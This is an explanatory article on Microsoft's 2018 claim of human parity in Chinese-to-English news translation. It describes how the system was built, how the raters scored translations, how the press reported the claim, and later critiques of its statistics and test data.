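# Microsoft's 2018 claim of human parity in Chinese–English news translation

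## What did Microsoft claim, and how was it reported?

On 14 March 2018 a team of 24 researchers at Microsoft reported that their computer system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators do. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) had bilingual raters score translations by the system and by professionals. They found no statistically significant difference between the scores, a result they called "human parity". They also reported that the system was significantly better than crowd-sourced translation, which is done by non-professionals who take small paid jobs online. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) later reassessed the study and attributed the parity finding to weaknesses in its evaluation.

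### Machine translation and how researchers score it

For decades most translation software was statistical. It split a sentence into short phrases, chose a likely translation for each and joined the results. Neural machine translation, which overtook this method in the mid-2010s, trains a single network on millions of sentences paired with their translations. One half of the network turns the original sentence into lists of numbers, and the other half produces the translation from them piece by piece. Training adjusts the network until it assigns high probability to the translation in each pair.

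Researchers then test the system on sentences that were not in its training data. They compare its output with a human translation of the same sentences, called the reference. The usual automatic score is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and is based on how many of the machine's word sequences, one to four words long, also occur in the reference.

Suppose the reference translation is "The minister resigned on Monday after the vote" and the machine translation is "The minister stepped down on Monday after the vote". Ignoring punctuation, the machine translation matches the reference in 7 of its 9 words, 5 of its 8 word pairs, 3 of its 7 three-word sequences and 2 of its 6 four-word sequences. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these proportions and lowers the score if the output is too short. This faultless translation scores about 51 out of 100, while one that gets the day wrong, "The minister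 resigned on Sunday after the vote", scores 50.

Hassan and colleagues based their claim on human ratings because a sentence can have several correct translations, and they considered comparison with a reference translation "nearly useless" for judging output close to human quality.

Microsoft took its test sentences from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which runs a news translation contest. The contest's 2017 Chinese-to-English test set, newstest2017, has 2,001 sentences with reference translations. The best entry in 2017, from the Chinese company Sogou, scored 26.40 BLEU on it. Combo-6, the Microsoft system with the highest human rating in the main result, scored 28.42.

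Hassan and colleagues also distrusted the WMT reference. They wrote that it was known to contain errors, and that crowd workers who produce such references often start from online machine translation or barely know one of the two languages. They therefore also commissioned a new translation, Reference-HT, from a vendor whose translators were told to work from scratch. Microsoft claimed parity with this version. Its claim to surpass crowd-sourced translation appears to rest on the WMT reference, since the only other human version in the test was a vendor's correction of Google Translate output.

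### Two precedents from 2016

Google had come close to a parity claim eighteen months earlier. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System: Bridging the Gap between Human and Machine Translation*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) asked bilingual raters to score translations from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, Google's older phrase-based system averaged 3.694, the new neural system 4.263 and human translators 4.636. The neural system thus closed 60% of the gap between the old system and the humans, which Wu and colleagues described as a 60% reduction in translation errors.

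"Google's Neural Machine Translation System" (2016) reported a gap between machine and human translation in all six language directions tested, with the lowest scores in Chinese to English. It called the two "nearly indistinguishable" only in some cases, on "relatively simplistic and isolated sentences". The human translations came from people fluent in both languages, a looser standard than the professional one Microsoft later adopted.

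Microsoft had already claimed human parity in speech recognition. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) compared the company's system with professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls. It used the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. On Switchboard, a set of calls between strangers, the professionals had an error rate of 5.9% and the system 5.8%. On CallHome, a set of calls between friends and family, the professionals had 11.3% and the system 11.0%.

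A second team doubted the human figures and organised its own transcription of the same test data. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), the team concluded that parity on Switchboard was attainable but "not achieved yet", and that on CallHome it was "a distant dream". Microsoft's speech group cited the new human error rates, 5.1% and 6.8%, in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), and accepted that the human error rate was not a fixed benchmark. Microsoft's 2016 system fell short of parity by these figures, although its own error rate had not changed.

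### The paper's wording and Microsoft's publicity

In the translation paper, Hassan and colleagues acknowledged that "previous similar announcements have turned out to be overly optimistic", and they limited their own claim. They had tested one language direction in one genre, on one test set and against a specific set of human translations, and they wrote that parity there "does not automatically generalize to other domains or language pairs". Parity meant that raters' scores did not separate the system from the human benchmark, not that the system was better or free of errors. In a sample of 500 sentences, they found incorrect words in 7.64% and missing words in 5.46%.

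Microsoft published two texts for a general audience on the same day. One was a long announcement by Allison Linn, a senior writer at the company. The other, *Neural Machine Translation reaches historic milestone*, was a post of a few sentences on Microsoft's Translator blog, with looser wording than the announcement.

| | Hassan and colleagues | Microsoft, announcement | Microsoft, Translator blog |
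|---|---|---|---|
| Material | The WMT 2017 news test, Chinese to English | "sentences of news articles", Chinese to English | Chinese to English, with no genre in the claim itself |
| Standard | No statistically significant difference in human scores | "the same quality and accuracy as a person" | "the same accuracy as a human" |
| Human side | Professional translations | "two independently produced human reference translations" | "a different set of human-produced translations" |
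| Limits | Other genres and languages; remaining errors | Translation not solved; favourable data; everyday vocabulary | None |

Linn limited the claim to news and hedged it, writing that the researchers "believe they have created" the first such system. But "the same quality and accuracy" means that the system's translations equal a person's, whereas the researchers had tested for a difference and not found one. A test can miss a real difference, for instance when it has too few ratings. The blog post went further. It mentioned news only in the sentence after its claim, to describe the test set, and it never named professional translators as the standard. Linn also described the sentences of newstest2017 as "professionally translated", which is hard to reconcile with the paper's criticism of the WMT reference.

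The researchers Linn quoted were more guarded than the headline, which announced a "historic milestone". Xuedong Huang, the technical fellow in charge of Microsoft's speech and translation work, was the most enthusiastic of them. He had led the group behind the speech recognition claim. He called parity "a dream that all of us have had" and added, "We just didn't realize we'd be able to hit it so soon."

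Arul Menezes, who ran the machine translation team, said the group had deliberately chosen a language pair with plenty of data and general-interest news with common vocabulary. They wanted to know whether a system could match a professional translator in this "best-case situation". Ming Zhou of Microsoft Research Asia cautioned that the team had not yet tested the system on real-time news stories. His colleague Tie-Yan Liu said no one knew whether machines would ever translate any text in any language pair with a human's accuracy and lyricism.

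Microsoft noted at the end of its announcement that the online demonstration included only some of the new techniques and that its products had none of the latest ones. In the paper's ratings, the company's public translation service was in the lowest-scoring group. One reader of the technology forum Slashdot pasted in some Chinese assembly instructions and called the result terrible, but this tested a different system and a different kind of text from those in the paper.

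### Press coverage

Technology sites reported the story within a day, mostly in the announcement's terms. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft claims breakthrough with AI that translates news* (2018) opened with an AI "capable of translating text with the same accuracy as a human", then specified Chinese and news in the sentences that followed. It also misreported Zhou's caution about real-time news as a remark about real-time translation of speech. TechCrunch's report, which Slashdot's *Microsoft Announces Breakthrough In Chinese-To-English Machine Translation* quoted at length, conveyed the caution correctly. TechRadar's *Microsoft’s new AI translates Chinese-to-English as well as a human translator* explained parity as "on par with what a professional human translator could accomplish". Two days after the announcement, The Star's *Microsoft bot expertly translates news from Chinese to English* (2018)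 told readers in Malaysia that bilingual journalists "may see their days numbered".

Two outlets added reservations. Engadget's *Microsoft says its AI can translate Chinese as well as a human* (2018) pointed out that the claim rested on "a lone test (albeit a thorough one)" of news stories, and suggested trying the system on social media posts, with their slang and grammatical errors. GeekWire accepted parity as "a huge accomplishment" but repeated Menezes's conditions, and called Chinese to English "something of a low-hanging fruit" because so much data exists. Neither they nor SiliconANGLE quoted anyone from outside Microsoft or explained how the researchers had defined parity.

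Slator, a trade site for the translation industry, did print the definition. It pointed out that Microsoft had put its claim in the paper's title, while Google's "nearly indistinguishable" had appeared on page 18 of a technical paper. It also complained that TechCrunch, GeekWire, TechRadar and ZDNet had taken parity at face value, which holds even for GeekWire, despite the conditions it reported. Slator also noticed, as the other reports did not, that raters had scored Sogou's 2017 system and the WMT reference so closely that the difference was not significant. By Microsoft's definition, Sogou had therefore already reached parity with a human translation of the same sentences, though nobody had announced it. Whether a system reached parity depended on which human translation it was compared with.

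The coverage first included outside expertise a week later, when CSA Research published *MT Reaches Human Quality?*, a commentary by the language-industry analyst Arle Lommel. He thought the paper "a good deal more careful" than the news reports, but cited reasons to doubt the broader claim from a conference talk by Macduff Hughes of Google. One is that raters who see only single sentences cannot catch errors of context. The Spanish "Fue a la tienda" can mean that he, she or it went to the shop, so "He went to the store" looks correct even if the previous sentence, which the rater cannot see, is about a woman. Another is that translators who are paid by the word, and know that nobody will reject their work, produce poor reference translations. Lommel concluded that machine translation had reached parity with "poor-quality human translation" under artificial conditions.

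Hughes worked for a competitor and had been talking about Google's software; it was Lommel who applied the criticism to Microsoft. The point about context applies fully, because Microsoft's raters also scored sentences one at a time. The point about poor references is weaker, because it fits the WMT reference, but Microsoft had commissioned a new translation for its main comparison, and Lommel offered no evidence about that translation's quality.

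### The 2016 survey milestone

Some readers compared the announcement with an earlier forecast. In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Its translation milestone was to perform about as well as a person who is fluent in both languages but unskilled as a translator, "for most types of text, and for most popular languages". The median forecast among the 42 who answered was eight years, or 2024. Writing for MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, DeCamp described Microsoft's result in *What Does It Mean for Artificial Intelligence to Achieve Parity* as well in advance of that date. The two are hard to compare because the survey used a lower human standard, an amateur, but its milestone required far wider coverage than one genre in one language direction. Microsoft's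 result therefore could not by itself meet the milestone.

DeCamp also questioned the word "professional". In the United States and many other countries, anyone may call themselves a professional translator, and she noted that Microsoft had not screened its translators for certification, training or years of experience. Editors and subject specialists also usually review a professional translation before it reaches the client. Hassan and colleagues described Reference-HT as the work of a vendor's translators, which leaves unclear how skilled they were and whether anyone checked their work.

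## How did the translation system work?

Hassan and colleagues built Combo-6, the system behind the parity claim, from nine translation networks that had the same basic design but differed in their training methods and data. Each network produced eight English versions of every sentence, and a separate program chose the best of all these versions.

### The baseline

That basic design was the Transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its first half, the encoder, represents each word or word fragment of the Chinese sentence as a list of 1,024 numbers, which six layers revise. Each layer updates a word's list with information from the other words and computes how much weight to give each of them. Because of this weighting, called attention, an ambiguous word gets different numbers in different sentences.

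The second half, the decoder, writes the English from left to right. At each step it computes a probability for every entry in a vocabulary of about 33,000 words and fragments, based on the Chinese sentence and the English it has produced so far. The probability of a whole translation y, given a Chinese sentence x, is the product of these steps:

p(y | x) = p(first word | x) × p(second word | first word, x) × …

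When translating, the decoder cannot check every possible English sentence, so it uses beam search, which keeps only the eight most probable partial translations at each step and extends them.

The input was always one sentence, so the network, like the raters, had no access to the rest of the article.

WMT supplied about 25 million sentence pairs for training, few of them news. United Nations documents provided 15.8 million pairs and CWMT, a Chinese collection of mixed material, provided 9 million. The news commentary corpus had only 332,000. Hassan and colleagues removed duplicates, very short and very long sentences, pairs of badly mismatched length, and sentences with stray characters, which left 18 million pairs.

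The baseline scored 24.2 BLEU on newstest2017. That figure looks reliable, because *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) reports 24.29 for a similar Transformer on the same test, averaged over at least five runs. The baseline was still 2.2 points below Sogou's 26.40. *Sogou Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT17* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes the Sogou entry as a combination of several networks with re-ranking.

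### Back-translation and dual learning

Most English text has no Chinese counterpart, but back-translation makes it usable for training. The researchers used a reverse model to translate English sentences into Chinese and added the resulting pairs to the training data. The Chinese side may contain errors, but people wrote the English side, which the network has to learn to produce. With these pairs added, the score rose to 25.57.

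Dual learning uses the reverse model to check translations. Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, explained it as a game between two people who each know only one language. The first sends a message through a translation model. The second can tell whether the result reads naturally, but not whether it is correct, and sends it back through the reverse model. The first then compares the returned message with the original. Neither player needs a human translation. In their French-to-English experiments, a model that started from a tenth of the paired data reached 27.50 BLEU with dual learning, against 27.49 for a standard model trained on all of it.

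In the 2018 system, the forward model translates a Chinese sentence x into an English sentence y. The reverse model then computes the probability of getting x back from y, and the logarithm of that probability is the reward. Training tries to maximise the average reward, weighted by how likely the forward model is to produce each translation:

expected reward = sum over all y of p(y | x) × log p(x | y)

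Suppose the Chinese sentence means "The minister resigned on Monday" and only two translations are possible. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Translation | Its probability | Probability of recovering the Chinese | Reward (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The minister resigned on Monday" | 0.6 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| "The minister resigned" | 0.4 | 0.001 | −6.91 |

The second translation omits the day, so the reverse model is unlikely to restore it. The expected reward is 0.6 × (−2.30) + 0.4 × (−6.91) = −4.14. If training shifts the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the expected reward rises to −2.76. The forward model is then less likely to omit the day, although nobody gave it a correct translation of this sentence.

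Because a real model has too many possible translations to add up, Hassan and colleagues sampled one at a time and adjusted the network in proportion to its reward, a form of reinforcement learning. Estimates from single samples are noisy, and Wu, Tian and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the parity system, called such training "highly unstable and inefficient". When they used BLEU as the reward and trained only on paired sentences, their best BLEU score was 24.72, a gain of 0.43.

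The reward can also be high for a clumsy word-for-word translation, because such a translation can be easy to turn back into Chinese. The 2016 method had a second reward for natural-sounding output, though with a weight of only 0.005, and the 2018 formula has no such reward.

Hassan and colleagues combined this with a second form of dual learning for sentences that do have human translations. It relies on a rule of probability. The chance of a Chinese sentence and an English sentence occurring together is the same whichever of the two comes first in the calculation:

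p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

Two models trained separately will usually violate this equation. The supervised form takes the logarithm of each side and adds the squared difference to the training penalty. If the two logarithms were −26 and −23, for instance, this would add 9 to the penalty. Separate language models supply p(x) and p(y).

*Dual Supervised Learning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2017) reported gains of 1.92 and 1.46 BLEU from Chinese to English on two older test sets, with an older type of network. The constraint was loose, as the penalty on English to French fell by only about 5%, from 1,546 to 1,468.

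With both forms of dual learning, the Microsoft network scored 26.51, slightly above Sogou's combined system. Hassan and colleagues did not report separate results for the two forms, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the 0.94-point gain over back-translation.

### Errors that build up from left to right

In training, the decoder predicts each word from the correct preceding words, but when translating it has only its own output, so an early mistake can lead to errors in everything after it. Researchers call this exposure bias. *Regularizing Neural Machine Translation by Target-bidirectional Agreement* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a sentence about two water tunnels. A left-to-right model started well but ended "and to help a secure water supply in California". A model that wrote the same sentence from right to left got the ending right but began "Supporter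 say the tunnel". Microsoft used two remedies for exposure bias.

The first was the deliberation network, which has two decoders. One produces a draft, and the other produces the final version, using the Chinese sentence, the whole draft and its own output so far to choose each word. The second decoder therefore has some information about the words still to come. *Deliberation Networks* (Xia, Tian and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the draft began with "egypt 's middle east peace agreement" and ended with "egypt said". The second decoder moved the attribution to the front, "egypt says the middle east peace agreement", which removed the suggestion that the agreement belonged to Egypt. Adding the second decoder roughly doubled the time taken to translate 3,003 English sentences into French, from 964 seconds to 1,924.

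Microsoft's announcement described the deliberation network as translating the same sentence "over and over", but the network in the paper made two passes. It raised the score from 26.51 to 27.40. Part of that gain came from using both decoders to score the candidate translations; without this step, the score was 27.20. Hassan and colleagues also trained the network on Chinese produced by the improved reverse model, so better synthetic data may account for some of the rest.

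Agreement regularisation, the other remedy, trains a left-to-right and a right-to-left model towards each other. In principle both should give a sentence the same probability. To take invented numbers again, a left-to-right model might give "She" a probability of 0.5 and then "left" 0.4, while a right-to-left model gives "left" 0.25 and then "She" 0.8. Both products are 0.2. In practice the models disagree, most of all about sentences in which one of them has gone wrong early. The method subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the usual training objective:

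objective = log p(human translation) − λ × KL(R, L) − λ × KL(L, R)

L and R are the probabilities that the two models assign to all possible translations. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when L and R are identical and positive otherwise. It appears twice because its value depends on their order. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty also has to be estimated from samples. The left-to-right model trains on the right-to-left model's translations as extra data. It also trains on its own translations, which get a positive weight when the right-to-left model assigns them a higher probability than the left-to-right model does, and a negative weight when it assigns them a lower one. The right-to-left model is trained the same way, with the roles swapped.

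This raised the back-translation system's score from 25.57 to 26.91. Zhang, Wu and colleagues reported a similar improvement on the same test set, from 25.53 to 27.21. On other Chinese test sets, their method's advantage was small for sentences under ten words and grew with length, as expected if the method reduces accumulated errors. It does not slow translation as a second decoder would, because only the left-to-right model is needed after training.

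### Joint training

Ordinary back-translation happens once, with a fixed reverse model. In *Joint Training for Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) turned it into a cycle:

1. Train a Chinese-to-English model and an English-to-Chinese model on human translations.
2. Translate English text into Chinese with one model and Chinese text into English with the other.
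3. Retrain each model on the human translations plus the pairs that the opposite model has produced.
4. Repeat with the improved models until scores on a separate development set stop rising.

Joint training keeps several translations of each sentence and weights them by their probability. Back-translation is the special case with one round, in which the single best translation gets full weight. With an older type of network, joint training raised the average Chinese-to-English score on five test sets from 34.97 to 39.67. These scores are not comparable with those on newstest2017, because each sentence in those five sets had four reference translations.

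Hassan and colleagues combined joint training with agreement regularisation. They trained four models together, with a left-to-right and a right-to-left model for each translation direction. The left-to-right Chinese-to-English model scored 27.38 BLEU, 0.47 more than with agreement regularisation alone.

### Selecting data from a larger corpus

All the networks described so far used only the data that WMT supplied. Separately, the team used 100 million sentence pairs from United Nations documents, film and television subtitles and the web. Many such pairs are faulty. For example, one side may translate only half of the other or be in the wrong language.

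To find the faulty pairs, the team trained a single network to translate in both directions on the 9 million CWMT pairs, which they considered clean and relevant. They gave it no marker to show which language a sentence was in, so that its encoder would represent Chinese and English in the same way. Averaging the encoder's output over the words of a sentence gives one vector of 1,024 numbers. The team then compared the vectors of the two sides, S and T, by the cosine of the angle between them:

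similarity = (S · T) / (|S| × |T|)

If the vectors had two numbers instead of 1,024, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0. The team rejected pairs with a similarity below 0.2.

Adding 35 million pairs chosen in this way gave 27.60 BLEU. Adding the same number chosen by an established method, which ranks sentences by their resemblance to a sample of relevant text, gave 26.68. The network and settings were the same, so the difference is good evidence for the filter. Using 50 million filtered pairs did not raise the score further (27.45).

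The paper's best single network scored 27.67. It used 35 million filtered pairs and a higher rate of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. But it was also one of the larger networks, and size alone had raised the back-translation score from 25.57 to 26.13.

### Choosing among the candidates

Nine networks each produced eight candidate translations of a sentence, so the final program had up to 72 English versions to choose from. It scored each version with a weighted sum of several measures and picked the one with the highest score, without merging any of them. Hassan and colleagues tuned the weights on the development set, using an algorithm that pushes the scores of better candidates above those of worse ones by a margin.

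The five most useful measures were the original network's own score, the fluency of the English as scored by a language model, the candidate's probability under a right-to-left model, its similarity to that model's best translation, and a round-trip test. In the round-trip test, the system translated the candidate back into Chinese and compared the sentence vector of the result with that of the original.

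| System | Training data | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer baseline | WMT | 24.2 |
| With back-translation | WMT | 25.57 |
| Back-translation and dual learning | WMT | 26.51 |
| The same with a deliberation network | WMT | 27.40 |
| Back-translation and agreement regularisation | WMT | 26.91 |
| The same with joint training | WMT | 27.38 |
| Best data-selection network | WMT and additional data | 27.67 |
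| Combo-6 | WMT and additional data | 28.42 |
| Sogou, WMT 2017 winner | Not given by Hassan and colleagues | 26.40 |

The variety of the combined networks mattered more than their number. Combining three data-selection networks gave a BLEU score of 27.84, barely better than the best of them alone. A combination of six networks from all three lines of work scored 28.32, nearly as high as Combo-6, which used nine. Combo-4, also with nine, had the highest score, 28.46.

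Combo-6 used nine variants instead of the best single network from each line of work. Three were data-selection networks, and three used agreement regularisation and joint training with different rates of dropout. The other three were labelled as dual learning with deliberation, but only one had a second decoder. The team replaced the second decoder with extra training data from a right-to-left model in one of the others, and with a model that generates text in both directions in the last.

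The BLEU steps depend on the WMT reference, which Hassan and colleagues distrusted. When they released their data, they also published scores against other references. Google's online system scored 33.56 against the WMT reference and Combo-6 scored 28.07, although human raters put Google's system in the lowest group. A likely reason is that some of the WMT translators had started from Google's output. The order was reversed against Reference-HT, where Combo-6 scored 20.70, Sogou 19.71 and Google 17.70. The gap between Combo-6 and Sogou was 1.70 points against the WMT reference and 0.99 against Reference-HT.

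BLEU is nevertheless the paper's only evidence about the separate methods, because the raters never scored any network on its own. They scored Combo-4, Combo-5 and Combo-6, each of which mixes all three lines of work and includes networks trained on additional data. Two combinations trained only on WMT data reached 27.92 and 27.82 BLEU, but the raters did not see those. The paper therefore cannot show which methods parity depended on, or whether parity required the additional data.

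## How was parity defined and measured, and what do Microsoft's own ratings show?

Whether the raters' scores amount to parity depends on the meaning of the word, for which Hassan and colleagues offered two definitions.

Under Definition 1, a machine reaches human parity if a bilingual person judges its translation to be as good as a human one. This is close to the everyday meaning, but it does not specify how many people have to agree, or on how many sentences. Under Definition 2, a machine reaches parity if there is "no statistically significant difference" between the scores people give to its translations of a test set and those they give to human translations of the same sentences. The team adopted Definition 2 because it let them test for parity with a standard statistical method.

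### From one rating to a result

Microsoft used source-based direct assessment. A rater saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation, and moved a slider to show how accurately the English conveyed the meaning, from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("Perfectly"). Microsoft did not ask raters separately how natural the English sounded.

In the 2017 WMT contest, raters had compared each translation with an English reference instead of the Chinese source. That method requires no knowledge of Chinese, but an error in the reference can lower the score of a correct translation. In an older method, raters ranked several translations of a sentence. Läubli and colleagues explain that ranking does not show how large the differences are.

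Some people give higher scores than others, so the team converted each score into a z-score:

z = (score − the rater's average score) / the rater's standard deviation

Suppose a lenient rater averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and a strict one averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20. An 85 from the first and a 60 from the second both become a standardized score of 0.5.

The team then compared the systems in pairs with the Mann–Whitney rank test. The test estimates how often a randomly chosen score for one system would be higher than a randomly chosen score for the other, which should be about half the time if the two are equally good. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this uneven if there is no difference between the systems. Hassan and colleagues counted p ≤ 0.05 as significant and grouped together systems that did not differ significantly.

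In explaining Definition 2, Microsoft's researchers had suggested a paired test, which would compare the two scores for each sentence. The Mann–Whitney test ignores which scores belong to the same sentence, so it usually needs more data to detect a difference when some sentences are much harder than others.

### Raters, samples and human translations

The team ran six rating campaigns, each with 15 bilingual crowd workers who each worked for about two hours. Each campaign covered nine sets of translations, three by humans and six by machines, and collected three scores for every translation. To catch careless workers, the team mixed in deliberately damaged translations and excluded anyone who failed to notice them. Christian Federmann, the co-author responsible for the rating software, did not help build the translation systems, and the developers had no access to the human translations.

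Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that Microsoft's paper does not explain how the company selected its raters or how well they knew the languages. The paper also gives no figures for how closely the raters agreed with each other, although Toral and colleagues acknowledged that the usual agreement statistic does not suit a scale from 0 to 100.

Three of the campaigns used the same random sample of sentences, Subset-1, and the other three each used a new one. Repeating Subset-1 was meant to check whether the result would hold with different raters, but nearly all the same workers came back, probably because the campaigns ran so close together. The repeats therefore mostly tested whether the same people rated consistently.

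The three human translations were Reference-HT, Reference-PE (corrected Google Translate output) and the WMT reference. The team distrusted the WMT reference but included it to check the quality of the two new translations.

### The scores

The main result combines the three campaigns on Subset-1, with at least 1,827 ratings per system.

| Group | Translation | Average score | Average z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
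| 1 | Combo-6 | 69.0 | 0.237 |
| 1 | Reference-HT | 68.5 | 0.220 |
| 1 | Combo-5 | 68.9 | 0.216 |
| 1 | Combo-4 | 68.6 | 0.211 |
| 2 | Reference-PE | 67.3 | 0.141 |
| 3 | Sogou | 62.3 | −0.094 |
| 3 | WMT reference | 62.1 | −0.115 |
| 4 | Microsoft's public service | 56.0 | −0.398 |
| 4 | Google's public service | 54.1 | −0.468 |

The parity claim is based on a comparison in which Combo-6 scored half a point higher than Reference-HT, a difference that was not significant. Reference-HT ranked first on all three fresh samples.

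| Sample | Reference-HT | Best Microsoft system | Combo-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset-2 | 68.6 (z 0.212) | Combo-5, 68.2 (0.200) | 67.9 (0.177) |
| Subset-3 | 67.4 (0.251) | Combo-6, 65.3 (0.147) | 65.3 (0.147) |
| Subset-4 | 66.6 (0.254) | Combo-6, 65.2 (0.179) | 65.2 (0.179) |

None of these leads was significant either, so each campaign met Definition 2. If Reference-HT and Combo-6 were equally good, Reference-HT would still lead in all three samples one time in eight, so the pattern is weak evidence by itself. But the main table comes from the only one of the four samples in which a Microsoft system ranked first. Hassan and colleagues did not add the other samples because z-scores are comparable only if raters have seen the same sentences, and the researchers could guarantee that only for Subset-1.

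The team also made what it called a preliminary count of errors in Combo-6's translations of 500 sentences. Apart from the incorrect and missing words mentioned earlier, 6.33% of the sentences were ungrammatical, 4.38% had a mistake in a name and 0.87% had words in the wrong order. A sentence can have several kinds of error, so the share with at least one was between 8% and 26%. (The percentages fit a sample of 458 sentences better than one of 500, because 0.22%, the smallest figure above zero, would be 1.1 sentences out of 500.) The team did not count errors in Reference-HT, so these figures cannot be used to tell whether the human translators made fewer.

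### Finding no difference is not finding equality

Definition 2 makes parity easier to reach with a small sample than with a large one, because a test with too little data can miss a real difference. Almost any reasonable system would meet the definition if it were tested on only five sentences.

The comparison with Reference-PE illustrates the problem. In the second and third campaigns on Subset-1, Combo-6 led Reference-PE by 0.071 and 0.088 in average z-score, but neither lead was significant, so the two were tied. When the team combined all three campaigns, the lead was only slightly larger, at 0.096, but the extra ratings made it significant.

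Federmann later studied this problem with two Microsoft colleagues, Wei and Kocmi. Their 2022 paper, *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, analysed 4,004 comparisons between translation systems from Microsoft's internal evaluations, with about 600 ratings per system. From Chinese to English, only differences above 2.6 points were significant at least 95% of the time. Microsoft's 2018 campaigns on the fresh samples were about the same size, so they were too small to reliably detect Reference-HT's leads over Combo-6 of 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points.

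The main result had three times as many ratings, but they covered few sentences. Other researchers could discover this because Microsoft had published its data on the day of the announcement to allow "external validation" of the claim. Microsoft's *Translator Human Parity Data* (2018) contains the individual scores with anonymous rater codes, the new human translations and the output of the Combo systems. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, found that the 1,827 ratings per system covered only 181 distinct sentences. About 200 of the ratings were quality checks, and the remaining 1,629 consisted of nine scores for each sentence. Repeated scores for the same sentences provide less evidence about a system's overall quality than scores for 1,629 different sentences would.

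We can calculate the effect on statistical power, the probability of detecting a difference of a given size. Suppose a Combo-6 score has a 0.47 probability of beating a Reference-HT score, instead of the 0.5 expected if the translations are equally good. With n sentences per system, the standard error of the estimated probability (its typical chance error) is about √(1/(6n)). The result is significant if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 0.5.

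| Sentences (n) | Standard error | True difference of 0.03, in standard errors | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.0105 | 2.85 | 0.81 |
| 181 | 0.0303 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

With 1,500 sentences, the estimate will be 2.85 standard errors from 0.5 on average, and chance will bring it below 1.96 in only about one test in five. With 181, the average is 0.99, so the estimate passes 1.96 only when chance exaggerates the difference. Graham and colleagues similarly calculate a power of 0.809 for 1,485 sentences, 0.156 for 165 and 0.192 for 220.

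Researchers conventionally aim for a power of at least 0.8. A test with a power of 0.17 misses the difference five times out of six. Microsoft could have achieved much higher power with the same 1,629 ratings by collecting each one on a different sentence, since newstest2017 has 2,001 sentences.

However, the figure of 0.17 is probably too low. An average of nine scores is more reliable than a single score, so Microsoft's data could reveal a given difference in quality more often than 181 single ratings could. How much more often depends on how much raters disagree about the same sentence. Microsoft's count of 1,827, on the other hand, overstates the evidence because it treats repeated scores for a sentence as independent.

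Definition 2 would still have a problem with a larger sample, because with enough ratings even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. To show that two translations are equally good, researchers must decide in advance what difference is negligible, then show that the true difference is smaller. Hassan and colleagues set no such limit.

### Chinese that was translated from English

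About 1,000 of the 2,001 Chinese sentences in newstest2017 had been translated from English, and Combo-6 translated them back into English. According to WMT's *Shared Task* (2017), the organisers took equal samples of English and foreign-language articles from online newspapers of August 2016 and had each sample translated into the other language. This saved money because the same test set could be used for both translation directions.

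Translated text, or translationese, tends to be simpler and more regular than original writing, which should make it easier for a machine to translate. Toral and colleagues compared the two halves and found that the original Chinese had a more varied vocabulary. In samples of about 22,270 words each, the ratio of different words to total words was 0.193 for original Chinese and 0.171 for translationese. Graham and colleagues found that 28 of the 30 entries they examined from WMT's 2017 and 2018 Chinese-to-English contests had higher human scores on translationese, with an average difference of 3.56 points across all 30.

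They also split Microsoft's ratings for Subset-1 by the origin of the sentences:

| Translation | Original Chinese (92 sentences) | Translated from English (89 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference-HT | 67.1 (z 0.185) | 70.0 (z 0.252) |
| Combo-6 | 64.3 (0.042) | 73.8 (0.434) |
| Reference-PE | 64.1 (0.020) | 70.3 (0.256) |
| WMT reference | 61.1 (−0.144) | 63.0 (−0.089) |
| Sogou | 56.2 (−0.345) | 68.8 (0.167) |
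| Google's public service | 48.5 (−0.717) | 60.0 (−0.214) |

Reference-HT and Combo-6 both scored higher on translationese than on original Chinese, by 2.9 and 9.5 points respectively. The tie in the main result thus came from averaging a human lead of 2.8 points on original Chinese with a machine lead of 3.8 points on translationese. The human lead matters more for the claim, because someone who wants Chinese news in English will seldom start from an article first written in English.

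Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2020), in *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested these differences for significance. Combo-6's lead on translationese was significant, but Reference-HT's lead on original Chinese was not. Reference-HT's six-point lead over the WMT reference was not significant either, which indicates how little 92 sentences can establish. The tie between Sogou and the WMT reference, which Slator had noticed, also hid two significant differences in opposite directions.

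The split also affects Microsoft's claim to have surpassed crowd-sourced translation. In the half that came from English, the WMT reference was the original English text rather than a translation. Raters scored it more than ten points below Combo-6, probably because they were judging how well it matched a faulty Chinese version. Toral and colleagues found that most of the Chinese translations had grammatical errors or wrong names. In one article, the title of a book about the Los Angeles Central Library had become "Los Angeles Central Museum" in Chinese. Combo-6 wrote "Museum", which matched the Chinese, while the original English had "Library", which did not. On text originally written in Chinese, where the WMT reference was a translation, Combo-6 led it by 3.2 points, which was not significant.

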